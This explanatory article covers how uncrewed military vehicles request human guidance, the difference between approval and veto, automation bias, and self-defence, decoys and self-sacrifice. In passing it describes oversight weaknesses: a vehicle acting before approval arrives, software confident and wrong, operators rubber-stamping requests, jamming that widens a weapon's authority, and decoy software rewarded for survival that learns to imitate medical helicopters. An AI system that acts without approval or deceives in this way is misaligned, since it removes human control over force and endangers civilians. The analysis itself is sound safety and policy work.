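When a group shrinks until it can no longer cover the coast road, the remaining aircraft can carry on, go home, or ask the crew what to do. In a request for guidance, a vehicle pauses or limits its action and puts a decision to a person. A planner has to specify five parts of this behaviour. For an aircraft that is following a truck towards the edge of its permitted area, they might be:

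| Part | On the coast road |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The truck will leave the permitted area within a minute |
| Message | A picture, the truck's position and heading, and the question of whether to follow |
| Action while waiting | Circle inside the boundary with the camera on the truck |
| Time limit | Two minutes |
| After silence | Drop the truck, log it and resume the search |

The last two rows are the easiest to forget because the request works without them whenever somebody answers promptly. If the request has no time limit, the aircraft circles until low fuel triggers another behaviour.

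What an uncrewed aircraft does while waiting for guidance can settle the question before its crew replies. A truck doing 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes. If the aircraft follows it across the boundary, it has already done what it was asking to do. If it stays behind, the truck may be out of sight by the time the crew replies. The planner has to decide which of these mistakes is easier to undo.

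A trigger can be a doubtful classification, a measured limit such as fuel, or a sign that the order no longer fits the situation. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's definitions leave it unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A planner could make the breakup of the formation a trigger, provided the software can recognise formations well enough to detect when one has broken up.

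A request for guidance should state what the system will do if nobody replies. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires the systems' displays to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. "Turning back at 14:10 unless ordered to follow" meets this requirement, but "Follow beyond the boundary?" doesn't. Each request also needs its own number, so that the software doesn't apply a late "yes" to a newer question.

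### Approval and veto

Several other messages look like requests for guidance on an operator's screen. They differ most in what silence means.

| Message | Example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "Following a truck at kilometre 5" | The vehicle carries on |
| Request for permission | "Approve an attack on this launcher?" | The vehicle does not attack |
| Request for guidance | "The two trucks have separated. Which one should the camera follow?" | The vehicle uses the fallback in its plan |
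| Plan with a veto | "Turning north in 30 seconds unless stopped" | The plan goes ahead |

Planners can write into the order that a vehicle must ask for permission, and a human need only answer yes or no. When the vehicle asks for guidance instead, the human may have to supply information it doesn't have, such as why one truck matters more than another.

Requiring approval and allowing a veto give different results when the operator is too busy to review every action. Suppose the software proposes 100 actions, 90 good and 10 bad, and the operator reviews 80% of each kind in time and judges those correctly. If each action needs approval, 72 good actions and no bad ones go ahead. With a veto, all 90 good actions go ahead, but so do two bad ones. The 18 extra good actions are well worth the two bad ones if the actions are camera movements, but if they are attacks, two of them hit something they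 shouldn't.

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared the two arrangements in a simulator. Twelve people each supervised one, two and four uncrewed aircraft in a search for targets. They controlled the aircraft manually, approved the software's proposals, or let the proposals run unless they vetoed them. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and 95% correct for others, and nobody told them which they had. Participants performed clearly better with approval than with manual control or the veto. An experiment this small is weak evidence about larger groups, but it counts against the assumption that approval must slow a team down.

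The same drone may allow an operator either to approve engagements or to veto them. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. If procedure requires that approval but the software doesn't, a new order could reduce the operator's role to a veto without any change to the drone.

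### "Terminate" or "obtain"

Under the 2023 US directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Semi-autonomous weapons and ships' automatic defences must also meet this requirement, because they are exempt only from the senior review.

The 2012 version required weapons to "seek" input, which a weapon can do by sending a message into a jammed channel. The new verb, "obtain", may just be an editor's preference, but read literally it requires an answer, so a weapon that gets no reply has to stop.

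Scharre (2023), an analyst at CNAS, pointed out that the original clause limited only how long an engagement could last, while the new one adds a geographical limit and allows for others. He also noted that the revision loosened the directive's standard for tests and procedures, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behave this way and now must only "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the revision removed the word "human" before "operator" from the definition of an autonomous weapon. This has little practical effect because the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second program could not supply the missing input.

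A larger weakness is that the clause applies when limits are broken and does not specifically address doubt. If a weapon is in the right valley at the right time but has mistaken a bus for a launcher, the clause would not trigger a request for guidance unless the commander had included a minimum certainty of identification among the limits.

This wording may change because the White House ordered an update in June 2026, partly to make sure that AI systems respect the chain of command. As of early December, no replacement text appeared to be public.

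### What an answer is worth

Asking takes time, so a planner needs some way of deciding when it is worthwhile. A simple rule compares the errors that a person's answer would prevent with the cost of waiting for it. The vehicle should ask when

(*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ) × *C* > *D*

where *p*ₘ is the machine's error rate on this kind of decision, *p*ₕ is the human's, *C* is the cost of an error and *D* is the cost of the delay. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the human is wrong 4% of the time, and an error costs 100 units, asking is worth (0.10 − 0.04) × 100 = 6 units. The vehicle should ask if the delay costs less than 6 and proceed alone if it costs more.

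This rule works well for a patrol. An aircraft that isn't sure which of two empty tracks to search first can reasonably decide for itself, since a wrong choice and a wait for a reply would each lose a few minutes. But suppose a weapon must decide whether to attack a launcher that is about to drive into a tunnel. The penalty for delay rises from 5 to 7, and under the rule the weapon now attacks without asking, though it is still two and a half times as likely as a person to be wrong. The rule removes the person because time is short, and an enemy can create that time pressure by driving towards the tunnel.

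A defender of the rule can answer that the penalty for killing civilians should be 1,000, not 100. Asking is then worth up to 60 units, and the weapon waits. But this leaves the decision to whoever chooses the numbers, probably long before the mission and perhaps under pressure to let more attacks through. Nobody can reliably measure the error rates in a new battle. The rule also considers only asking and acting, and omits holding fire, which is nearly always possible when the target is a truck.

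For decisions about force, it is therefore safer to have a fixed rule that the weapon does not attack without valid approval, whatever the consequences of delay. Some launchers will escape into tunnels as a result. Crews of missile defences can't approve each shot, so they have to give permission in advance through the settings. The formula can still govern requests about routes, cameras and search patterns.

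States have not agreed on such a requirement. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, relays a *Washington Post* report that a UN draft on autonomous weapons required a person to check military targets identified by AI before any strike. According to the *Post*'s unnamed sources, the American and Russian delegations had the requirement removed on the last day of the September 2026 talks.

### Software that is sure and wrong

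The rule needs an error rate for the decision at hand, and the vehicle usually has to estimate its own. If the software is wrong 10% of the time but estimates 1%, it calculates that a person with an error rate of 4% would make more mistakes than it does. It then never asks, even when waiting would do no harm. Raising the level of confidence below which the vehicle must ask won't help much, because the dangerous mistakes are those it makes with high confidence.

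Engineers call software calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Calibrated software can still fail badly on some kinds of pictures. For example, it might label 1,000 pictures of trucks with 90% confidence each. In 950 of them the trucks look familiar, and it labels 884 correctly. In the other 50 the enemy has covered its trucks with a new tarpaulin, and it labels only 16 correctly. Overall it is right on 900 of the 1,000 pictures, which exactly matches its reported confidence, but it mislabels about two-thirds of the pictures with the tarpaulin.

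One way to find such cases is to run several separately trained models and ask a person whenever the models disagree. This catches errors that the models don't share, but if they all learned from the same pictures, they may all give the same wrong answer.

Conformal prediction turns confidence into a rule for asking. Testers run the software on pictures whose contents they know, and set a cut-off that the correct label passes in, for example, 90% of cases. In use, the software keeps every label that passes the cut-off. If exactly one label is left, the vehicle proceeds, and otherwise it asks. With a cut-off of 0.25:

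| Scores for the picture | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher 0.90, crane 0.07, bus 0.03 | Launcher | Proceed |
| Launcher 0.62, crane 0.30, bus 0.08 | Launcher, crane | Ask |
| Launcher 0.97, crane 0.02, bus 0.01 (it is a bus under a tarpaulin) | Launcher | Proceed, wrongly |

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies the method to robots that plan with a language model. If a person tells such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the table, both options may pass the cut-off, in which case the robot asks which one the person means. The method's guarantee holds only on average, over cases like those in the test set. It does not cover an enemy who changes the tarpaulins, as the last row of the table shows.

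In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argued that models rarely answer "I don't know" because common tests score a wrong answer no worse, which rewards guessing. They suggested announcing a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. In *AbstentionBench*, also from 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 language models questions that had no known answer, lacked necessary information or rested on false premises. Additional training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average. Newer models may do better, and written questions are very different from camera images, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable software will request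 guidance when it should.

Some triggers should not depend on the software's confidence. The aircraft can ask for guidance whenever two trucks have met out of sight, an identification is more than ten minutes old, or radar and camera disagree. It can also send a person a random sample of the decisions it was confident about. Only this last check could reveal an error nobody had thought of, though the sample would have to be fairly large to catch a rare one.

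People can also be confident and wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A request for approval would have changed nothing, because Ramos would have received it and approved it. His sources may also have been less independent than they seemed, since soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near tend to think they see the enemy.

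Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but not make them, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. His case supports his view of the software better than his view of lethal decisions. It shows that an assumed human error rate of 4% may not hold after twenty hours without rest.

### Twenty vehicles, one operator

Human attention is also limited in quantity. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, emphasise the need to manage the mental load on people who work with autonomous machines. A rough estimate of the load from requests takes one multiplication:

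attention needed = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × time per request

If each vehicle requests guidance six times an hour and each request takes 45 seconds to handle, twenty vehicles need 90 minutes of attention every hour, which is more than one operator can give. Ten vehicles need only 45 minutes, but some requests will overlap and have to wait. The waiting times below assume that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around 45 seconds, as in a standard queueing model.

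| Vehicles | Attention needed per hour | Average wait before the operator starts on a request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.5 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 10 | 45 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 13 | 58.5 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 90 minutes | Keeps growing |

With ten vehicles, about 39% of requests would still be unopened after two minutes. The aircraft that gave the crew two minutes to answer about the truck would often resume its search because the operator was busy with another vehicle. Its log would record only that nobody replied.

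Real requests are also likely to bunch together. If fog covers the road, ten aircraft may request guidance in the same minute, and the last one waits six minutes and 45 seconds while the operator deals with the other nine. Sorting the queue by urgency helps, as long as the aircraft don't all mark their requests urgent. Grouping the requests helps more, because the operator can answer one question about fog for all ten.

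Supervisors can also cut the time per request. If the screen shows a recommended answer and a large button, an operator may need 15 seconds instead of 45, and twenty vehicles then take only 30 minutes of attention an hour. The benefit depends on what the operator stopped doing in the other 30 seconds.

### Taking the machine's word for it

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Some students had a computer aid that announced most of the events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

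The participants were students rather than trained crews, and the laboratory task involved no casualties. The first result still matters for requests, because operators of a vehicle that usually requests guidance learn to assume that all is well when it doesn't. An operator who used to check the map every few minutes may stop doing so, and will then miss a vehicle that is following a bus by mistake but has not requested guidance because its confidence is high.

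*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) examined a decision closer to the use of force. Participants briefly saw images marked with symbols as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its symbol and had to recall which it was and decide whether to attack. After they first answered, a robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, they changed their answers most of the time. If a person is right 70% of the time and gives way in 60% of disagreements, their accuracy in those cases falls to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss.

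The order of steps in that experiment favoured independent judgement, because people committed themselves before the robot spoke. An officer whose screen already shows a box marked "artillery" sees the software's answer first. Operators can also trust good software too little. An operator who checks everything twice makes every other vehicle in the queue wait longer.

### A detour of seven per cent

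In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) work through a detailed example of a request, using a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. They use the story to argue against "meaningful human control" as a standard for military robots. They define control as requiring a person to oversee the machine directly and be able to step in. That needs a reliable communications link and gives up much of the speed for which armies buy autonomous machines.

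They would replace it with command. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to achieve the purpose. Western armies already claim to treat human subordinates this way, and call it mission command. They accept that the mutual trust in mission command would be missing, because a machine cannot return its commander's trust and the commander can only have confidence in it.

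The story goes as follows:

1. A soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft.
2. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander picks the covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed.
3. The commander sets two triggers. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above the normal limits. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the total travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.
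4. The vehicle repeats the main points of the order back to the commander.
5. The dry track throws up dust, which makes the vehicle easier to see. It slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey, and sends a short message to say so.
6. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message to the commander, but the message doesn't get through.
7. The vehicle sends another message saying that it is going ahead immediately, and takes the detour.
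8. Partway round, the commander receives the notice and approves. The soldier reaches the hospital.

The vehicle was within its limits when it sent the message about dust, so that message was a report. It requested guidance about the tree, but began its detour without an answer. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle lacked approval at that point, but they consider the detour a proper use of mission command because a good human subordinate would have done the same.

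They are probably right about this journey. On a 40-minute trip, the 5% limit is two minutes, and the detour takes two minutes and 48 seconds, which is 48 seconds over. Waiting even one minute for an answer would have added more time than that. The vehicle was also unarmed, and the patient needed a surgeon.

The order was not as good as the result. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean "tell me and carry on" or "tell me and wait". The 5% trigger also applied only to changes of route, so a vehicle that lost 4% to slow driving and another 4% to a detour would be 8% late without having to ask. And the commander didn't say what the vehicle should do if it got no reply. It relaxed one of its own constraints, so losing contact gave it more authority.

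One more sentence would have fixed this: "If you can't reach me within a minute, take any covered detour that adds less than 10%." The omission could have been noticed at step 4 if the vehicle had also been required to repeat back what it would do when nobody answered. The paper mentions an earlier version of meaningful human command, by the researcher Devitt, that handles silence more directly. It uses instructions modelled on those a patient writes for doctors in case the patient becomes unable to speak.

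### Lost, jammed, or always approved

Of the three harder tests for this kind of order, an ordinary dead zone is the easiest. Nobody is causing it, and the vehicle has a record of where its last message got through. If that place is 200 metres back, the vehicle could return there and ask again, which at 20 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds each way. The vehicle in the story doesn't consider this. Going back would have been a poor choice if the question was about a small detour, but a good one if the only way round led through a minefield.

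Jamming is harder to handle because an opponent chooses when the request fails. A jammer can stop a vehicle that halts when it gets no reply, or widen the authority of one that is allowed to do more without a reply. For an ambulance, stopping is the worse outcome, so the planner can reasonably let it continue within limits. For a weapon, wider authority is the worse outcome, because nobody should be able to turn a request for permission into an attack by jamming the link. An opponent can also keep requests from being answered without jamming, by putting out decoys that trigger more requests than the operator can handle.

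Some weapons have no means of requesting guidance. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew without any link to them. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Even with a working radio, a request might not have saved the civilians, since a drone about to clip a roof has no time to wait for an answer. An earlier request might have helped if the drone had been able to recognise that people were near the tanks.

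Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that human control over jammed drones is an illusion, because only what people entered before launch still counts. That is fair for a drone free to pick any target in a category, but too strong for one ordered to break off when nobody answers, since its operators made the most important decision in advance.

The third test does not require an opponent. An operator who approves every request has the same error rate as the machine, so *p*ₘ − *p*ₕ is zero and asking has no benefit, but the delay does as much harm as before. The log still makes the oversight look excellent because it shows an approval beside every action. In the story, the vehicle was already halfway round the tree when the commander approved the request, and the approval would look the same in a log whether the commander had studied the map or only pressed a button.

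Supervisors can find operators who approve requests without checking them by including deliberately wrong requests in exercises. If an operator approves nine out of ten of those, a fixed requirement for human approval provides very little protection. Telling the operator to concentrate may help for a day, but it probably helps more to send fewer requests and phrase the important ones so that "yes" isn't an answer. For example, an operator can answer "Continue following the truck?" with one tap, but has to look at both pictures to answer "Which of these two trucks did you clear this morning?"

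## Self-protection, decoys and self-sacrifice

An aircraft that circles while it waits for an answer is easy to shoot at. If someone beside the coast road opens fire, the aircraft can try to save itself in several ways, all of which interfere with its task.

| Behaviour | What the vehicle does | What the crew loses |
|---|---|---|
| Evade | Changes speed and direction unpredictably | The camera may lose the truck, so its identification lapses |
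| Hide | Lands, stops or moves behind cover, and switches off its transmitters | Contact with the vehicle |
| Withdraw | Leaves the area | The watch on the road |

Autonodyne's Greased Pig/Dither is a preventive form of evasion in which the vehicle makes quick, random movements before anyone has fired. A gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. If the aircraft accelerates sideways at *a* for *t* seconds, it ends up ½*at*² from that point. At 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres after two seconds but only 2.5 metres after one, so random movement works much better against a distant gun, whose shells take longer to arrive, than a close one. It helps less against a guided missile, which keeps correcting its course.

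Evasion has to be automatic because a shell arrives before a crew can respond to a request for guidance, but the crew can still decide beforehand where the vehicle may go. Hiding needs the strictest limits because software that learns from experience where nobody shoots at it may start circling over hospitals and markets. The law forbids armed forces to use civilians as shields and requires them, as far as feasible, to keep military equipment away from populated areas. An order that permits hiding should therefore include a map of places where the vehicle may not hide.

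Scharre notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers only armed platforms, so an unarmed surveillance drone can evade or hide in any way its designers choose without a review under the directive.

### Shooting to save a machine

Unlike a soldier who fires in self-defence, an uncrewed vehicle that uses force to defend itself is protecting property and perhaps a mission, rather than a life.

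In a war, the distinction matters less because enemy forces are lawful targets whether or not they are attacking. Baker (2025) points to displays of force with uncrewed vessels by Ukraine and Russia in the Black Sea and by the Houthis in the Red Sea. Ukraine's military intelligence service says that one of its uncrewed boats shot down a Russian helicopter with a missile in December 2024. The helicopter was a lawful target, so Ukraine did not need to show that the boat was defending itself.

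In the best-known seizures outside war, the United States did not fire to keep its uncrewed vehicles. China seized a US Navy underwater vehicle in the South China Sea in 2016. The United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded its return, and China gave it back within a week. In 2022 an Iranian naval ship took a Saildrone Explorer, an uncrewed surface vessel, in tow. The ship released it after American forces told the crew who owned it, according to the South China Morning Post opinion article *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels*. The article argues that Iran may have had good reasons for the seizure, since the vessel was a militarised version of a scientific craft and was on a surveillance mission.

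The legal basis for firing would have been weak. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, explain the American position that government vessels on non-commercial service are immune from foreign arrest, search and inspection, whether or not they carry a crew. They add that remote operators "arguably" keep the right to protect property aboard, but that right is much narrower than a right to kill a boarding party. The argument also depends on the craft being a ship, a term the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define. Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that a government can deny the craft is a ship and claim the convention's protections do not apply.

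Losing an uncrewed vehicle does not necessarily entitle a country to retaliate. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice limits that term to the gravest uses of force, but the United States rejects the limit. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Chinese think tank SCSPI, objects that the US Navy's legal handbook lowers the threshold for self-defence in its passage on cyber operations. Even if destroying a drone is an armed attack, the response must be necessary and proportionate. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* answers only "maybe" to whether a country may use limited force some time after the loss.

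In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He may have had other reasons, but by his own account the absence of a crew helped prevent the strike.

### A looser rule for robots than for crews

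American policy has moved towards letting weapons that choose their own targets defend uncrewed systems. In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted such weapons from a senior review if they defended crewed bases or platforms. The 2023 directive extended the exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, a four-legged robot. He also questioned whether vehicles as different as an armed robot dog and a submarine-hunting drone present the same risks.

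The wording supports his concern. The Department of Defense limits the exemption for crewed ships to local defence against massed or sudden attacks but sets no such condition for uncrewed vehicles, so a weapon can qualify more easily if it protects a drone than if it protects sailors. Both exemptions cover only weapons that target objects, but those objects can include boats and helicopters, which usually carry people.

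Exempt weapons still need an operator who can stop them, and the operator needs a communications link to do so. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact, and the same limit would also make sense for weapons used in self-defence.

A better rule would depend on whether the target could be carrying people. An uncrewed vehicle could shoot automatically at a missile or a small drone if the debris would fall somewhere safe. If a boat approached, the vehicle would move away, warn the boat and call the crew. If nobody approved the use of force, the vehicle would let itself be captured. Opponents could exploit this rule by sending fishermen to tow drones away, but losing a drone, which a government can demand back, is better than killing a fisherman.

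### Decoys, ruses and perfidy

A vehicle can also protect itself, or something else, by deceiving the enemy. A distraction draws attention, while a decoy makes an observer mistake one thing for another. Autonodyne's Distract behaviour, which the company lists as offensive, uses highly visible manoeuvres. Its Decoy behaviour, listed as self-defence, moves vehicles so that they resemble another type of vehicle or seem to be doing a different job. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* includes deception among the tasks for uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones.

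The law permits most deception in war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection or requires them to grant it, with the intent to betray that belief. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a similar prohibition.

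| Deception | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small drone reflects radar like a bomber | Ruse | The law does not protect bombers |
| A drone pretends to have crashed | Ruse | The law protects a wounded soldier but not a damaged machine |
| An uncrewed boat flies a neutral flag and lowers it before attacking | Ruse, if the boat counts as a warship | Warships may fly a false flag until they attack |
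| An armed drone poses as an airliner | Prohibited, and perfidy if it kills someone that way | Military aircraft may not pose as civilian ones |
| A ground robot marked with a red cross explodes at a checkpoint and kills a guard | Perfidy | It abuses the protection of medical vehicles |

Article 37 prohibits perfidy only if it leads to someone's death, injury or capture. It might therefore not cover a drone that displayed a red cross to destroy an unattended radar, although a separate rule forbids misuse of the emblem. As both sides replace crews with machines, more such deceptions may harm only equipment.

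Perfidy also requires intent, which has to come from a person. Suppose engineers train decoy software in a simulator where gunners rarely fire at anything that flies like a medical helicopter. The training rewards the drone for staying in the air, so the software may learn to imitate medical helicopters, though nobody told it to. A commander who approves "Decoy" without further limits would be approving that imitation as well. Listing what the vehicle may imitate would be safer.

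### A hospital ship that looked like a warship

In the Naval Postgraduate School's "Hospital Ship EM Decoy" mission (EM stands for electromagnetic), the enemy sends false warship signals. This reverses the usual deception, because the signals invite an attack instead of trust in a protected status. For the same reason, they are not perfidy in the strict sense. Using them is still unlawful, mainly because both sides must respect and protect hospital ships.

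Brutzman and colleagues compare the mission with the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in 2000. The attackers used a small boat that looked harmless and killed 17 American sailors. US prosecutors have charged the alleged organiser with perfidy, among other crimes. Brutzman and colleagues note that the Cole's rules of engagement hindered its crew's response to the suspicious boat. A rule strict enough to protect the hospital ship could leave a crew exposed to a similar attack.

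The school describes the swarm's attack on the hospital ship as a war crime. War crimes generally require intent, and an honest mistake about a target is usually not enough, so a court would first try to establish what the people in charge knew. Even without intent, failing to make feasible checks would violate the duty to verify targets. An officer who knew that a hospital ship was nearby, and still activated a swarm with no identification step, would find it hard to claim an honest mistake.

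Brutzman and colleagues claim that having a human confirm any counterattack also speeds up the defence. They are right if the signals are false, because the swarm starts looking for the real intruders sooner. If a real warship is about to fire, confirmation delays the counterattack. The defenders can reduce the risk from this delay by separating protection from counterattack. While an officer checks the source of the signals, the swarm could move into a defensive position and shoot down any missile that appears.

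Brutzman and colleagues also propose a four-level scale for qualifying uncrewed systems. A vehicle at the lowest level may help rescue a sailor under close supervision, and one at the highest may use force where an enemy is trying to deceive it. This order is sensible because an enemy can trigger any automatic act of self-defence.

### What "self-sacrifice" can mean

People use "self-sacrifice" for several kinds of loss, and only some of them involve a choice by the machine.

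| Event | Example | Who chooses the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon destroys itself in its own attack | An explosive drone dives into a radar | The person who launches it |
| A vehicle shields something else | A drone flies between a missile and a crewed aircraft | The commander permits it, and software may choose the vehicle and the moment |
| A commander sends a vehicle where it will probably not survive | A robot drives first through a minefield | The commander |
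| A vehicle destroys itself to avoid capture | A drone burns its computer after a forced landing | People set the conditions, and software may judge whether they have been met |

Even when an explosive drone chooses its own target, people may have already decided that it will be destroyed. *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) uses Israel's Harpy as its example of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy searches for enemy radars and is designed to explode on the one it finds, so whoever launches it has already accepted its loss.

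Autonodyne's Sacrifice behaviour steers a vehicle into a chosen target, much as the company's Impact behaviour does. An officer who selected Sacrifice to shield a convoy, as its name suggests, might get a collision instead.

Shielding can leave the most decisions to software. If a missile will arrive in ten seconds, a program has to detect it, choose a drone and move that drone into the missile's path. Ukraine's interceptor drones, some of which ram Russian attack drones, combine shielding with attack. They protect the people below by hitting a target and destroying themselves, usually under an operator's guidance.

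Sending a vehicle into danger doesn't require any special behaviour. In the school's pirate mission, if the robots run low on ammunition, the team has to decide whether they should fight to the finish or stand in reserve. An order to fight to the finish would only remove the usual instruction to withdraw, and the robots would otherwise behave as before.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep their vehicles from being captured. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 and later displayed aircraft modelled on it. When a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea in March 2023, the operators brought the damaged drone down in the water and, according to press reports, erased sensitive software remotely. Erasing data protects most secrets without hurting anyone. An explosive charge triggered by handling is much more dangerous, because its sensor cannot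 distinguish an enemy engineer from a child. How often it threatens the wrong people depends on how often civilians or friendly soldiers find drones that land away from base.

### Expendable and attritable

A force that can accept losing a vehicle has less need for it to destroy or defend itself. "Expendable" and "attritable" describe how willing the force is to lose a vehicle, not what the vehicle's software does. The force expects to lose an expendable vehicle in use, while it plans to recover an attritable one but can accept its loss.

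*Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024), a report for a US Defense Department information centre, traces the first official use of "attritable" to a 1999 Pentagon test report on the Predator drone. The testers called the Predator attritable because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million, and added that losing one over enemy territory would not compromise sensitive technology.

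| Source | Loss expected | Loss acceptable | Loss to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Force | Disposable: lasts for one or very few missions | Attritable: should survive the mission | Survivable: its loss would significantly affect how the force fights |
| US Air Force | Expendable: single use, very low cost | Attritable: 1 to 100 uses, $2 million to $20 million | Sophisticated: many uses, high cost |
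| Legislation in Congress on drones that accompany crewed aircraft | Expendable: up to $3 million | Attritable: up to $10 million | Exquisite: up to $25 million |

The American cost figures for attritable systems, collected by Milonas and colleagues, are inconsistent. A $15 million drone is attritable under the Air Force's definition but too expensive to qualify under the legislation. The Air University wanted attritable systems to be cheap and in service by the hundreds of thousands, but even at $2 million each, 100,000 would cost $200 billion. The Pentagon had also not set a general service life or reliability standard for the category, so a buyer who specifies an "attritable" aircraft still has to state how many losses are acceptable.

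### When is a drone worth losing?

Suppose a drone worth 1 unit can put itself between a missile and a crewed aircraft worth 40. Without the drone, the chance of losing the aircraft is 0.10, and with it the chance is 0.04. The expected saving is

(0.10 − 0.04) × 40 = 2.4

Losing the drone costs 1, so the exchange is worth 1.4 units on average. Small changes can reverse the result:

| Situation | Expected saving | Expected cost | Better choice |
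|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, as above | 2.4 | 1 | Use the drone |
| A second drone would cut the risk from 0.04 to 0.02 | 0.8 | 1 | Keep the second drone |
| The first drone cuts the risk only from 0.10 to 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | Keep the drone |
| Debris has a 2% chance of killing someone below, a loss valued at 100 | 2.4 | 3 | Keep the drone |

The first calculation leaves out the debris, although a falling aircraft would endanger people too. It also leaves out any explosives on the drone, which might go off above a town. The drone may have the only video of who fired, so losing it can destroy evidence that an investigation will need. If the drone was relaying signals for two other aircraft, they may lose their link and fly home.

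As with the formula for requesting guidance, the answer depends on values that someone chose beforehand. The 40 units combine the price of an aircraft with the lives of its crew. If a civilian death were valued at 50 instead of 100, the cost in the last row would fall to 2 and the software would use the drone again. It would also do so if the aircraft's value were raised to 80. A commander has to approve these values before launch, because ten seconds is too short to debate them. A map of places where the drone may not intercept anything is safer for civilians than a value assigned to their deaths, because raising the aircraft's value cannot override the map.

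### Holding fire with nothing to lose

Roboticist Ronald Arkin, who developed the ethical governor, sees a moral advantage in robots being expendable. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that armed robots need little or no drive to preserve themselves, so they can hold fire when a target is uncertain. A commander can also risk the robot to find out more.

Suppose a man by the road points a long object at an uncrewed ground vehicle, and in one such case out of 20 the object is a rocket launcher. Always waiting would lose at most one vehicle per 20 encounters, while always shooting would kill 19 harmless people for every attacker. The decision is much harder for a soldier in the vehicle's place, because waiting carries a 5% risk of facing a rocket.

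The advantage of having no crew to protect depends on the vehicle's orders. A vehicle will not hold fire if its owner has armed it to defend itself, which the 2023 exemption makes easier to do. Commanders may also be reluctant to risk a $25 million aircraft, even with nobody aboard. If the vehicle is guarding soldiers, holding fire puts them in danger, even though the vehicle has no crew.

Critics reply that governments may be more willing to use force when they can lose machines instead of soldiers, because leaders then have fewer deaths to explain. The Royal Air Force's strategy partly supports them. It lists reasons why losing an uncrewed aircraft is more tolerable, including its much lower cost, and concludes that commanders could use such aircraft in higher-risk environments. This is evidence that armed forces will accept more dangerous missions, but it doesn't show that governments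 will start more wars.

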